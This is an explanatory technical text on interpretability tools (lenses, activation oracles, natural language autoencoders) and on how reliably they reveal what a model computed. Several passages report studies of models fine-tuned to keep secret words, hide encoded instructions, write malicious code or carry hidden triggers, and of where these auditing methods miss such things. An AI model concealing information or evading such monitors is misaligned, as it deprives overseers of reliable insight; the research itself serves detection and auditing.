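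## Turning internal states into words with lenses and verbalizers

A label describes what a neuron or feature does across many texts, but investigators often want to know what a model represented at one point in one text. The model's written reasoning may not reveal this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lenses and verbalizers work from the model's activations instead. A lens turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens, and a verbalizer turns it into sentences.

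### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

A language model already has a way of turning activations into words: the unembedding matrix, which it applies after the last layer to get a score, or *logit*, for every token. The *logit lens* applies the same step to an activation $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

where norm is the model's final rescaling step, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

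This works only if a direction means the same thing at layer $\ell$ as at the last layer. In late layers it roughly does, because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it. In early layers, the top tokens are often meaningless. The *tuned lens* is meant to fix this by training a separate map for each layer to match the model's final predictions. But such a map tends to show the final prediction before the model has reached it. On the river prompt, it might show "Danube" at a layer where the model was still processing Budapest.

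Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported this problem in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, and introduced the *Jacobian lens* as an alternative. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the final-layer activation would change if each number in an earlier activation changed slightly. The researchers calculated the effect of a small change at position $t$ on that position and every later position $t'$, then averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts:

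$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial\, h_L(t')}{\partial\, h_\ell(t)} \text{ over all prompts and all pairs } t \le t',$$

where $L$ is the last layer.

To read an activation, they multiply it by this average and then apply the usual last step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers. At the last layer, the first number is the score for "Danube" and the second is the score for "Budapest", but at layer 20 the order is reversed. If we ignore the rescaling, the logit lens would give "Danube" the higher score for the layer-20 activation (3, 1). The Jacobian swaps the two numbers to give (1, 3), so the Jacobian lens correctly gives "Budapest" the higher score.

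Averaging matters because a single prompt can be misleading. In a text about food, the direction for Budapest might strongly raise the score of "goulash" a few words later. In most other prompts it wouldn't, so "goulash" nearly vanishes from the average while "Budapest" stays. The list therefore contains words that the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later, across many contexts, though the model may not output them in the current one.

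In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through "crookedly", the top tokens included "arithmetic" and "math" at earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven". In the last few layers, they switched to "edly", the rest of the word. The top tokens from roughly the first third of the model were mostly noise.

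The Jacobian lens also leaves out a great deal. It has no entry for concepts that take more than one token to write. Gurnee and colleagues split the activations for about 100 concepts into a part that 16 of the lens's directions could express and a remainder. The first part typically held only 6% to 7% of the variance, but it affected the model's answers much more than the remainder did. When they asked the model to think of a sport, for example, and replaced the first part with that of another sport, the other sport appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainder instead, this happened in only 5%.

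A word's absence from the lens's list is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. Sonnet 4.5 used that category when it continued with "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the list at any point. When the researchers instead asked it to name the part of speech, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage.

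### What filtering does to a token list

Researchers have since produced many variants. In an overview of them, mischief (2026), in *the logit lens zoo*, loosely defines a lens as anything that turns activations into output that is somewhat interpretable and "maybe causally relevant". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved Jacobian lens called the J++ lens. The original gives every position equal weight in the average, although some positions contribute very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens first sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and calculates a separate Jacobian $J_{\ell,c}$ for each cluster $c$. It then combines them with learned weights:

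$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_c w_c\, J_{\ell,c}.$$

In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that produce poor lists. The J++ lens also calculates the derivatives in a modified way, and a final filter removes spurious tokens from the list.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. They present this as an early result, like one a colleague might share at a lab meeting. If the result holds up, it is a good reason to use the new lens, because missing an intermediate step such as "Budapest" matters more than how tidy the list is.

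But filtering also removes evidence about how noisy the list was. Suppose one activation's raw list is "river", "Budapest", "Danube", and another's has the same three words scattered among forty fragments of code and punctuation. After filtering, the two lists look identical, though the second deserves much less confidence. A filter could also remove a token that looks like noise but isn't. The fragment "sch" among the promoted tokens of the "Austria-Hungary" feature was a reason to doubt that label, and filtering it out would have hidden that reason. So anyone who writes a description from a filtered list should keep the raw list alongside it.

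### From a token list to a sentence

Even a perfect list isn't an explanation. At "Hungary" in the river prompt, the invented lens output was "river", "Budapest", "bank", "Danube", "Europe". A person or a language model might turn this into "The model has worked out that the capital is Budapest and is now recalling which river flows through it." Most of that sentence isn't in the list:

| Part of the sentence | What the list contains | What the writer has added |
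|---|---|---|
| "the capital is Budapest" | "Budapest" | That the model represents Budapest as the capital |
| "has worked out … and is now recalling" | Five tokens from one layer | An order of events |
| "which river flows through it" | "river" and "Danube" | A link between the river and the city |
| Nothing | "bank" and "Europe" | The decision to leave them out |

Each addition is reasonable, and someone could check the order of events against the lists from other layers. But a language model given the prompt could write the same sentence without the list, because it can also name the capital of Hungary.

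The subject model's attitude to a word is even harder to determine. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the Jacobian lens returned "secretly" and "trick". Gurnee and colleagues interpret these words as signs of the model's intentions, which fits what they knew about its training. The same words could presumably appear when a harmless model reads a story about a swindler. In other experiments, a concept appeared in the lens more often when the model was told to ignore it than when it wasn't mentioned, and merely mentioning a concept could have almost as much effect as telling the model to focus on it. So the explanation "the model is concentrating on citrus fruits" could be wrong if the model had only read the words "citrus fruits". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the lens directions pick out something significant but warns that it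 is easy to read too much into after-the-fact analysis of such results.

Some systems already leave this interpretation to a language model. Shone and Dunlap's Claude agent, for example, worked partly from lens readouts. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) describes earlier tests in which auditing agents with access to tools such as the logit lens and SAEs examined models trained to keep a secret. In the Taboo task, each model gave hints about a word such as "moon" but never said it. The best interpretability method for this task used the logit lens and found the word only 4% of the time.

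### Putting an activation into a prompt

A verbalizer takes the activation itself as input, rather than a list of tokens. The simplest approach requires no training. *Patchscopes* and *SelfIE*, both from 2024, patch an activation into a prompt template such as "In one sentence, X means". Researchers replace the model's vector for "X" with the activation they want to explain, and the model's continuation is the explanation.

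A model has some ability to put its activations into words because its later layers already use them. But it doesn't normally receive those activations as input. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a copy of the subject model middle-to-late-layer activations in place of a word's vector, without training it for the task, it wrote nonsense. They consider training substantially more effective.

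### Training on questions with known answers

*LatentQA*, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model to answer questions about activations. Training requires questions with known answers, but nobody can look up what an activation represents. Pan and colleagues therefore used synthetic conversations in which the assistant was instructed to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. They trained a model to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour from the conversation's activations, using the instruction to determine the correct answers. According to Karvonen and colleagues, researchers had trained and tested such models only on narrow tasks, such as describing a system prompt or what a model believes about its user.

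*Activation Oracles* are LatentQA models with more varied training. The prompt for an oracle contains the number of the layer, one or more placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add an activation $v$ from the subject model to the oracle's own activation $h$ at each placeholder:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

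The formula scales the added vector to the same length as the existing one, $h$. If $h$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, so an activation of (0, 20) becomes (0, 5) and $h'$ is (3, 9). An activation of (0, 2) would give the same result. The oracle can therefore accept vectors from different layers and sources without further adjustment, but its output can't reflect how large the original activation was.

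The training set has about a million examples of three types:

| Type | Source of the activations | Example of a task | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Conversations with an instructed assistant | "What is the assistant's tone?" | The instruction |
| Classification | Texts from seven existing datasets, such as film reviews | "Is this statement true?" | The dataset's label |
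| Context prediction | 1 to 20 consecutive tokens of any text | Predict up to 20 tokens before or after them | The text itself |

Context prediction is useful because any text can supply training examples. Training took 10 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B.

A reader could have answered nearly all the training questions from the text alone. The tests were harder because the answers weren't in the text. In Taboo, the subject model had learned a secret word in fine-tuning, and the oracle's training had included no activations from fine-tuned models. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best method based on interpretability tools. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed instructions hidden in an encoded string and had learned not to reveal them. The oracle identified the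 instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

Karvonen and colleagues also used the oracles to study models fine-tuned on bad advice. They gave an oracle the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the same harmless prompt. From this, the oracle could identify that one model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The oracles matched or beat the other interpretability methods on all four tasks, and on three they also matched or beat the methods that use only the model's text.

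These results show that oracles can find information that isn't in the prompt, but a single answer still can't be trusted. An investigator who asked for the secret word in Taboo would have got the wrong one about four times out of five. A simple text-only method also did surprisingly well. It has the subject model write the user's side of the conversation, starting from words such as "The secret is", and it worked better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

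More varied training data usually helped, and ten of the twelve combinations of model and task did best with all three types of data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question could also shift scores by about 10% in either direction. A question can also give away the expected answer. For example, an oracle asked whether the subject model takes the user for a Russian speaker can give a plausible answer without relying on the activation.

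*SAEVerbalizer* doesn't have this problem because its prompt is always the same. It learned from Neuronpedia labels to describe SAE features from their directions. Meng and colleagues add a feature's direction to the verbalizer's activations at the layer the SAE came from and train only the layers after it. They leave the earlier layers fixed so that the direction keeps its meaning. With 12,000 training examples for each layer, the 27-billion-parameter verbalizer's agreement with strictly filtered Neuronpedia labels fell with depth, from 49% at layer 16 to 20% at layer 53. This may be because adding the direction later leaves the verbalizer fewer layers in which to use it. Quadrupling the training data raised agreement at layer 16 by about seven percentage points.

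When Meng and colleagues inserted several directions at once, the verbalizer wrote an explanation that combined their meanings. With a simple linear map, it could also read features from a different language model. The map could be trained on ordinary text, without labels for the second model's features. But the verbalizer can pick up the habits of the labeller whose explanations it learned from.

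### How a natural language autoencoder works

Oracles and SAEVerbalizer both need answers to learn from, and these limit what researchers can teach them. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) replaces the answers with a test: can another model rebuild the activation from the description? An NLA consists of two language models:

- **The verbalizer** is a copy of the subject model. Its fixed prompt asks for four or five short passages that describe a vector, and the activation takes the place of one token in the prompt. The verbalizer then writes its description one token at a time.
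- **The reconstructor** is another copy, cut off after the layer $\ell$ that the activation came from. It reads the description and nothing else. A learned linear map, plus a constant, turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

If $AV$ is the verbalizer and $AR$ the reconstructor, training minimizes the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

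$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\Big[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $h$ is an activation and $z$ is a description that the verbalizer wrote for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first rescale every activation to a length of 1, so an NLA, like an oracle, has no information about its overall size.

The size of the loss is hard to interpret by itself, so they report the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

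$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Take a toy dataset with two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. Suppose the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.4, 0.9) for the second. The squared errors are 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 and 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17, which average 0.125. The FVE is 1 − 0.125/0.5 = 0.75.

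### The warm start

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin training with a *warm start*, because the verbalizer's first descriptions would be nonsense if it and the reconstructor started as plain copies of the subject model. They cut snippets of text off at random points, record the subject model's activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 write a summary of each snippet. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. The warm start alone usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

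The prompt asks Opus for the four or five features of the text most important to a language model for predicting what comes next, not just a summary, with a focus on what the model must be "thinking about". For example, one snippet about a purge at the Korean royal court in 1519 ended mid-name, at "the Annals of the Jos". Opus wrote that the next tokens had to complete "Joseon Dynasty". It also mentioned the formal style of a historical chronicle and predicted that the account of a cabinet meeting would include quoted speech.

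Opus only had the text, so its summary is an educated guess about the subject model's activation. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt deliberately "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. The finished NLAs still write in Opus's format of short paragraphs with bold headings, and they could also have inherited its assumptions about what a language model tracks. If Opus's summaries always mentioned genre because it assumed models track it, the verbalizer would start out mentioning genre too, whether or not the activation contained much information about it.

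### The reinforcement learning step

After the warm start, the NLA trains without summaries. Each step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of activations from the subject model.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of each one.
3. Have the reconstructor rebuild the activation from each description, and reward the description according to how small the error is.
4. Adjust the verbalizer to make descriptions with higher rewards more likely, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce its errors.

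The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it picks words one at a time, and the error can't pass back through those choices as it does through ordinary calculations. In its simplest form, the reward is

$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2.$$

Suppose the verbalizer writes three descriptions of the activation for "Hungary". The error is 0.5 for "a text about Europe", 0.3 for "a question about a river in a capital city", and 0.4 for "a question about Hungary". The average reward is −0.4, so the river description becomes more likely and the one about Europe less likely. The reconstructor also takes a training step on the same descriptions, so it gets better at using whatever the verbalizer writes.

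FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling adds about the same amount. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, not counting the warm start. By comparison, the oracle that took 90 hours on H200s was for a model more than twice as large.

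Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. It writes around 500 tokens per activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts and analyse only selected parts of long ones.

It is less clear how much reinforcement learning improves the descriptions themselves. They became more informative in all the researchers' tests, but some gains were small. For example, the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's score on a set of classification questions rose only from 83% to 86%. The researchers also turned verbalizers from different stages of training into question-answering oracles. All of them beat an oracle that had no earlier training in reading activations, but the one from the warm start sometimes did better than those with more training. Models trained only to reproduce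 the 1 to 50 tokens before an activation were often about as good, and they took less compute to train. Much of a verbalizer's skill may therefore come from training to turn activations into any sort of text.

### What the reconstruction loss leaves out

The loss rewards a description only for how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it, not for being true or readable. If the verbalizer wrote "Vienna" whenever an activation represented Budapest, and the reconstructor learned to turn "Vienna" into the activation for Budapest, the reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false.

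The two models could also develop a code that people can't read. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while FVE kept rising. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the warm start and a penalty that discourages the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far during training. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, and gave the results to the reconstructor. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. This test would miss a consistent swap of Vienna for Budapest, because the swap would survive translation into French. Writing quality also declined steadily during training.

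The verbalizer could also take a shortcut by copying out the subject model's text, which the reconstructor could then process as the subject model did. NLAs do sometimes quote sentences from the context, but many training contexts are too long to copy in full because descriptions are limited to fewer than 500 tokens. The researchers suggest that this limit may push the verbalizer towards describing the model's processing. They also expect that enough further training would probably lead to a hidden code. Even current NLAs make false statements about the text at a substantial rate.

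### What a lens, an SAE and an NLA can each express

The same activation can lead to very different outputs. The last row of the table gives invented outputs for "Hungary" in the river prompt.

| | Lens | SAE | NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Ranked list of tokens | Strengths of numbered features | Several short passages |
| What it can name | Anything with a one-token name | Anything in its dictionary, once a feature has a label | Anything the verbalizer can put into words |
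| Can it state how ideas are related? | No | Only if one feature represents the relation | Yes |
| Path from activation to output | A fixed map | A simple calculation | An entire language model |
| Example | "river", "Budapest", "Danube" | Feature 48113 at 3.1, feature 20771 at 1.8 | "A question about the river through Hungary's capital; the answer is probably the Danube" |

An SAE can represent things that have no convenient word, such as a position inside nested brackets, but its dictionary may have gaps, such as a missing feature for a rare idea. An NLA isn't limited to a fixed list. Lenses and SAEs also assume that each concept corresponds to a direction, so an NLA might find information that an activation stores in a form they can't read. Some information may be impossible to put into words, however. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that might be unable to describe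 a hidden trigger for its bad behaviour, even though other tools can detect the trigger.

All three methods describe what an activation contains at one layer and position. When used on a single activation, they don't show how the subject model computed it or what later layers will do with it.

The NLA's flexibility also makes its output harder to trace. Anyone can recalculate the scores that put "Budapest" second on a lens's list, or how much of an activation feature 20771 accounts for, but nobody can identify the part of an activation that led an NLA to write "the answer is probably the Danube". The verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge of geography. If the activation represented only Hungary, a capital and a river, the verbalizer could infer the Danube and might write the same sentence as it would if the subject model had already found the answer.

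## Whether a verbalizer reports the subject model or its own knowledge

When a verbalizer writes "the answer is probably the Danube" for the river prompt, the content could come from three sources:

- what the subject model computed, if it had already found the Danube and the activation represents it
- the input text, if the activation retains enough of the prompt for the verbalizer to recover the question
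- the verbalizer's own knowledge of geography

*Privileged information* is information about the subject model that its input and output text don't reveal. Only what the subject model computed can count, because an investigator already has the prompt, and any language model can supply general knowledge such as the name of the river in Budapest.

### Answering from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined a benchmark that researchers had used to show that verbalizers work. It asks for facts in six categories, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The subject model processes a text that names the country or athlete, and the verbalizer answers from the activations. Li and colleagues added a *text-only baseline*, an ordinary copy of the model that received the text and the question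 but no activations. These are the average scores with Llama 3.1 8B in every role:

| Method | What it received with the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | Activations of all tokens | 0.64 |
| Patchscopes (untrained) | Activation of one token | 0.38 |
| Text-only baseline | The original text | 0.64 |
| Text-only baseline | Text reconstructed from the activations of all tokens | 0.64 |

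Patchscopes did worst even though it produced one answer for each layer of the verbalizer and was counted correct if any of them was right. With Mistral's Ministral 8B, the text-only baseline scored 0.68 and the trained verbalizer 0.61.

The trained verbalizer may have used what the subject model had computed, despite the tie. Llama can name the currency of the United States whether it serves as subject model, verbalizer or baseline, so this benchmark can't distinguish the three sources.

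The last row of the table comes from an experiment on *activation inversion*, recovering the input text from activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate inversion model on 8.8 million passages and used it to reconstruct the benchmark's texts from layer 15. An ordinary Llama answered the benchmark's questions as well from the reconstructions as from the originals. Reconstructions from a single activation were worse, and Llama averaged only about 0.31 with those from the best inversion model. That was still well above the 0.10 that Patchscopes averaged with a single attempt from the same layer. A verbalizer could therefore do well on the benchmark by recovering the text and answering the question itself, though the experiment doesn't show that verbalizers do this.

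### When the two models know different things

Li and colleagues gave the subject model and the verbalizer different knowledge to separate the sources. They made up a set of people with six attributes each, including a country of origin and a favourite food, and fine-tuned the subject model on their biographies and interviews. The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the original, the facts fit the names, so someone called Ahmed Hassan might come from Egypt. In the shuffled version, the facts may not fit the names, so he might come from Italy. In the fantasy version, the facts are invented as well as the people.

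The verbalizers had learned nothing about these people at first. In two further tests with a larger fantasy dataset, Li and colleagues taught the facts to both models or only to the verbalizer. The scores are averages over the six attributes:

| Facts | Who had learned them | Text-only baseline | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Subject model | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
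| Shuffled | Subject model | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | Subject model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fantasy, larger set | Both models | – | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Fantasy, larger set | Verbalizer | – | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The trained verbalizer seemed to have some success on the original facts, but it was apparently guessing from the names. Its score fell almost to zero when shuffling made the names useless as clues, and its answers about the model that had learned the shuffled facts matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. Patchscopes did better on the shuffled facts mainly because of sports and board games, where there are few likely answers and it had many attempts.

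The zeros for the fantasy facts are weaker evidence, because a verbalizer that has never seen an invented word may be unable to write it even if the activation represents it. The last two rows are stronger evidence. In them, the verbalizers scored about the same whether or not the subject model had learned the facts. Guessing probably accounts for part of these scores, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers. Even so, a reader who took the answers as reports about the subject model would have credited it with knowledge it didn't have.

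These results may underestimate what a verbalizer can do. The facts were hard to find in the activations even without a verbalizer. When both models had learned them, a simple classifier trained on the activations averaged only 0.25. Li and colleagues also averaged their main results over layers 1 to 15, and the subject model may not have recalled a fact by the earliest of these layers. They used models with about 8 billion parameters and don't rule out that larger verbalizers would be more faithful.

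### Facts that only the subject model has learned

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their activation oracles, which had more varied training. They made their own 100-person version of the dataset and gave each fine-tuned subject model only the words "My name is" and a name. The oracles for three open models identified about 14% of the attributes, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 identified 35%.

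The input text can't explain this success because it contained only a name. General knowledge doesn't explain it either, because shuffling had broken the link between names and facts. The models without oracle training indicate roughly how often a guess is right. That leaves what the subject model had learned. The same reasoning applies to the secret words that the oracles recovered in the Taboo game.

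It is unclear how much better an oracle could have done on PersonaQA. The subject models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get 50%. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the activations may not represent the facts robustly.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, made a better-controlled comparison using NLAs. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models to play Taboo, each with a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). All three copies then processed the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and the original model's verbalizer described their activations. The descriptions named a copy's own word at 12% to 25% of the positions in the shared text, and another copy's word at no more than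 2.8%. The text and the verbalizer were the same each time, so the difference must come from the activations.

This is strong evidence that a verbalizer can convey privileged information, but not that most of what it writes is privileged. Fine-tuning a model to keep one word secret may leave an unusually clear trace. Karvonen and colleagues point out that realistic training changes a model in many more ways than their narrow fine-tuning did.

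Results are worse on tasks closer to what an investigator would want to know. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released Qwen3 oracles were at or near chance on three tasks in which recovering nearby text couldn't help. One task, described in the blog post *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, used maths problems with and without a necessary piece of information. The researchers found 54 neutral fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that could appear in attempts at either kind of problem, so the text was identical but the subject model's situation differed. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified the missing information.

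In another experiment, the researchers asked an oracle to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the subject model wrote it. The oracle kept suggesting 10 and 12, even when the answer was −8,369. But the oracles did respond to activations. When the researchers weakly steered a model towards talking like a pirate, an oracle detected the change while the model's text still looked normal to another language model.

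The same researchers found a clear case of an oracle using its own knowledge. Chinese models such as Qwen3 often refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or lie about them, so the researchers hoped that an oracle could reveal the facts a model was withholding. The oracle produced the censored facts, but it is a fine-tuned Qwen3, and it sometimes revealed more without any activations than with them. Its training had apparently weakened its own censorship. The researchers recommend that all future evaluations of oracles include a *no-activation ablation*, which tests the oracle without activations. Changing the training may also help. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest but significant reductions in hallucination and vagueness from training data designed so that an oracle can't succeed by recovering the text.

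### Choosing a strong enough text-only baseline

Whether information counts as privileged can depend on who reads the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether NLA descriptions reveal things that Qwen3-8B can't report when asked. They asked Qwen for a blogger's age group, the period of an old book or the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. Qwen answered from either the text or NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight positions in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question.

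Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better from the text alone. A good enough reader can therefore infer the writer's native language from the essays, and an investigator could simply ask Opus for it. The descriptions are more useful as evidence that Qwen represents the native language without being able to report it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the activations may retain only traces of the writer's grammar, and the verbalizer could have inferred the language from those.

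A baseline that reads the whole transcript is also hard to beat at predicting behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a language model estimates whether a given edit to the prompt would change the subject model's behaviour. It receives the transcript and, in some conditions, can make up to five calls to an oracle or an NLA. According to Bazzani and Mossing, neither tool improved on the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do in other circumstances. If so, even a perfectly faithful verbalizer would fail this test.

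### When an oracle leaves out what it has read

Verbalizers can also fail to report something that an activation represents. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on a fine-tuned model's activations made the oracle worse at reading that model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B for the Taboo game, each with one of five secret words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"). They then trained a separate oracle on the activations of each copy, and a base oracle on those of the original model. The table gives the results for copies that gave helpful hints and whose fine-tuning data was all about the game.

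| Oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

Each oracle was specifically bad at detecting the secret word of the model it was trained on. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse.

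The oracle still represented the secret word. A simple classifier could identify it from the oracle's own activations at layer 33, with accuracy well above the 20% expected from guessing. Bersia and Gaintseva then removed the changes that training had made to the oracle, a few layers at a time. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word's probability, so training had changed how the oracle turned its representation of the word into an answer. The oracle may have learned to ignore traces of the word because they were present throughout training, whatever the right answer was.

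The high scores in this study are not good evidence of access to privileged information. Bersia and Gaintseva took the activations from the subject models' replies, some of which contained hints, so an oracle could have inferred the word from the text. The difference between the oracles' scores is more informative, because they all read the same activations. That difference was much smaller for models trained to refuse to give the word away, on which all the oracles did worse. The study covers one base model and five words, and nobody has shown the same result for secrets a model learns in ordinary training. Still, the difference means that an oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that the subject model doesn't represent it.

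### How the question affects the answer

An oracle's answer also depends on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%, such as replacing "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second wording gives the oracle a reason to agree with. The researchers used a single, narrow set of training questions, which probably made their oracles more sensitive to wording than necessary.

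They argue that unprompted descriptions are stronger evidence than answers to questions, because an NLA's fixed prompt contains no hint of what the investigator suspects. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, although nobody had asked about the user's language. In five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the NLA repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and hardly ever mentioned any other.

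Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also speculate that a verbalizer given only one activation is less able to draw its own conclusions than a model that rereads the whole transcript. The inversion results are consistent with this, since much less of the text could be recovered from a single activation than from a full set.

However, a fixed prompt doesn't remove the verbalizer's own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about a made-up Oxford study during training, and the NLA's descriptions sometimes named the study. The verbalizer had started as a copy of that model, so it had learned about the study too, and the name could have come from either the activation or the verbalizer's memory. Although this may not matter to an investigator who only wants to find out what the model knows, it is a serious problem for anyone who claims that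 the model had the study in mind when it wrote a particular answer.

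## False statements in explanations that pass the reconstruction test

An NLA's description can contain false statements about the subject model's text, which anyone can check against the text. When Claude Opus 4.6 finished the couplet about the rabbit, some of its NLA's descriptions referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that wasn't in the prompt. Such a statement is a *confabulation*, a specific claim that the evidence doesn't support, made without any sign of doubt. NLA training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, but this evidently doesn't remove confabulations.

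### How often the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text, including a passage about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims, judged whether the text supported them and sorted them by how specific they were. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, give these figures for Anthropic's results:

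| Type of claim | Example of the type | Share of claims that were true |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named person or thing | The text mentions a historical figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. For example, one description mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the passage never named. This is the Korean title of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, so the claim was wrong but close. Haiku misjudged some claims, so the percentages are approximate.

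Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described each of the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often claims in the final token's description also appeared in the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This may be partly because claims about themes recur more often than claims about details, and are more often true.

The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but relevant claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy to be reliable for a single description, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any one claim.

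These results cover only claims that Haiku could compare with the input text. The text can't confirm a claim such as "the model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their results don't cover claims about the model's thinking, which are the ones investigators most want from an NLA. Those claims could be more or less reliable than claims about the text, but the same verbalizer writes both. The descriptions generally agreed well with the SAE features active on the same text, but the features usually stood for broader concepts than the claims did, so this agreement supports the descriptions' themes more than their details.

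### Where the false statements come from

One suggested cause is that the verbalizer is a complete language model, so it can infer details that are not in the activation, such as the name of a likely king when the text is a chronicle of the Korean court. The warm start may encourage this because its summaries quote names and phrases from the text whether or not the activation contains them.

Reinforcement learning could also reward false details directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this less likely because the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But they might have expected the rate to fall, since true claims help reconstruction more than false ones.

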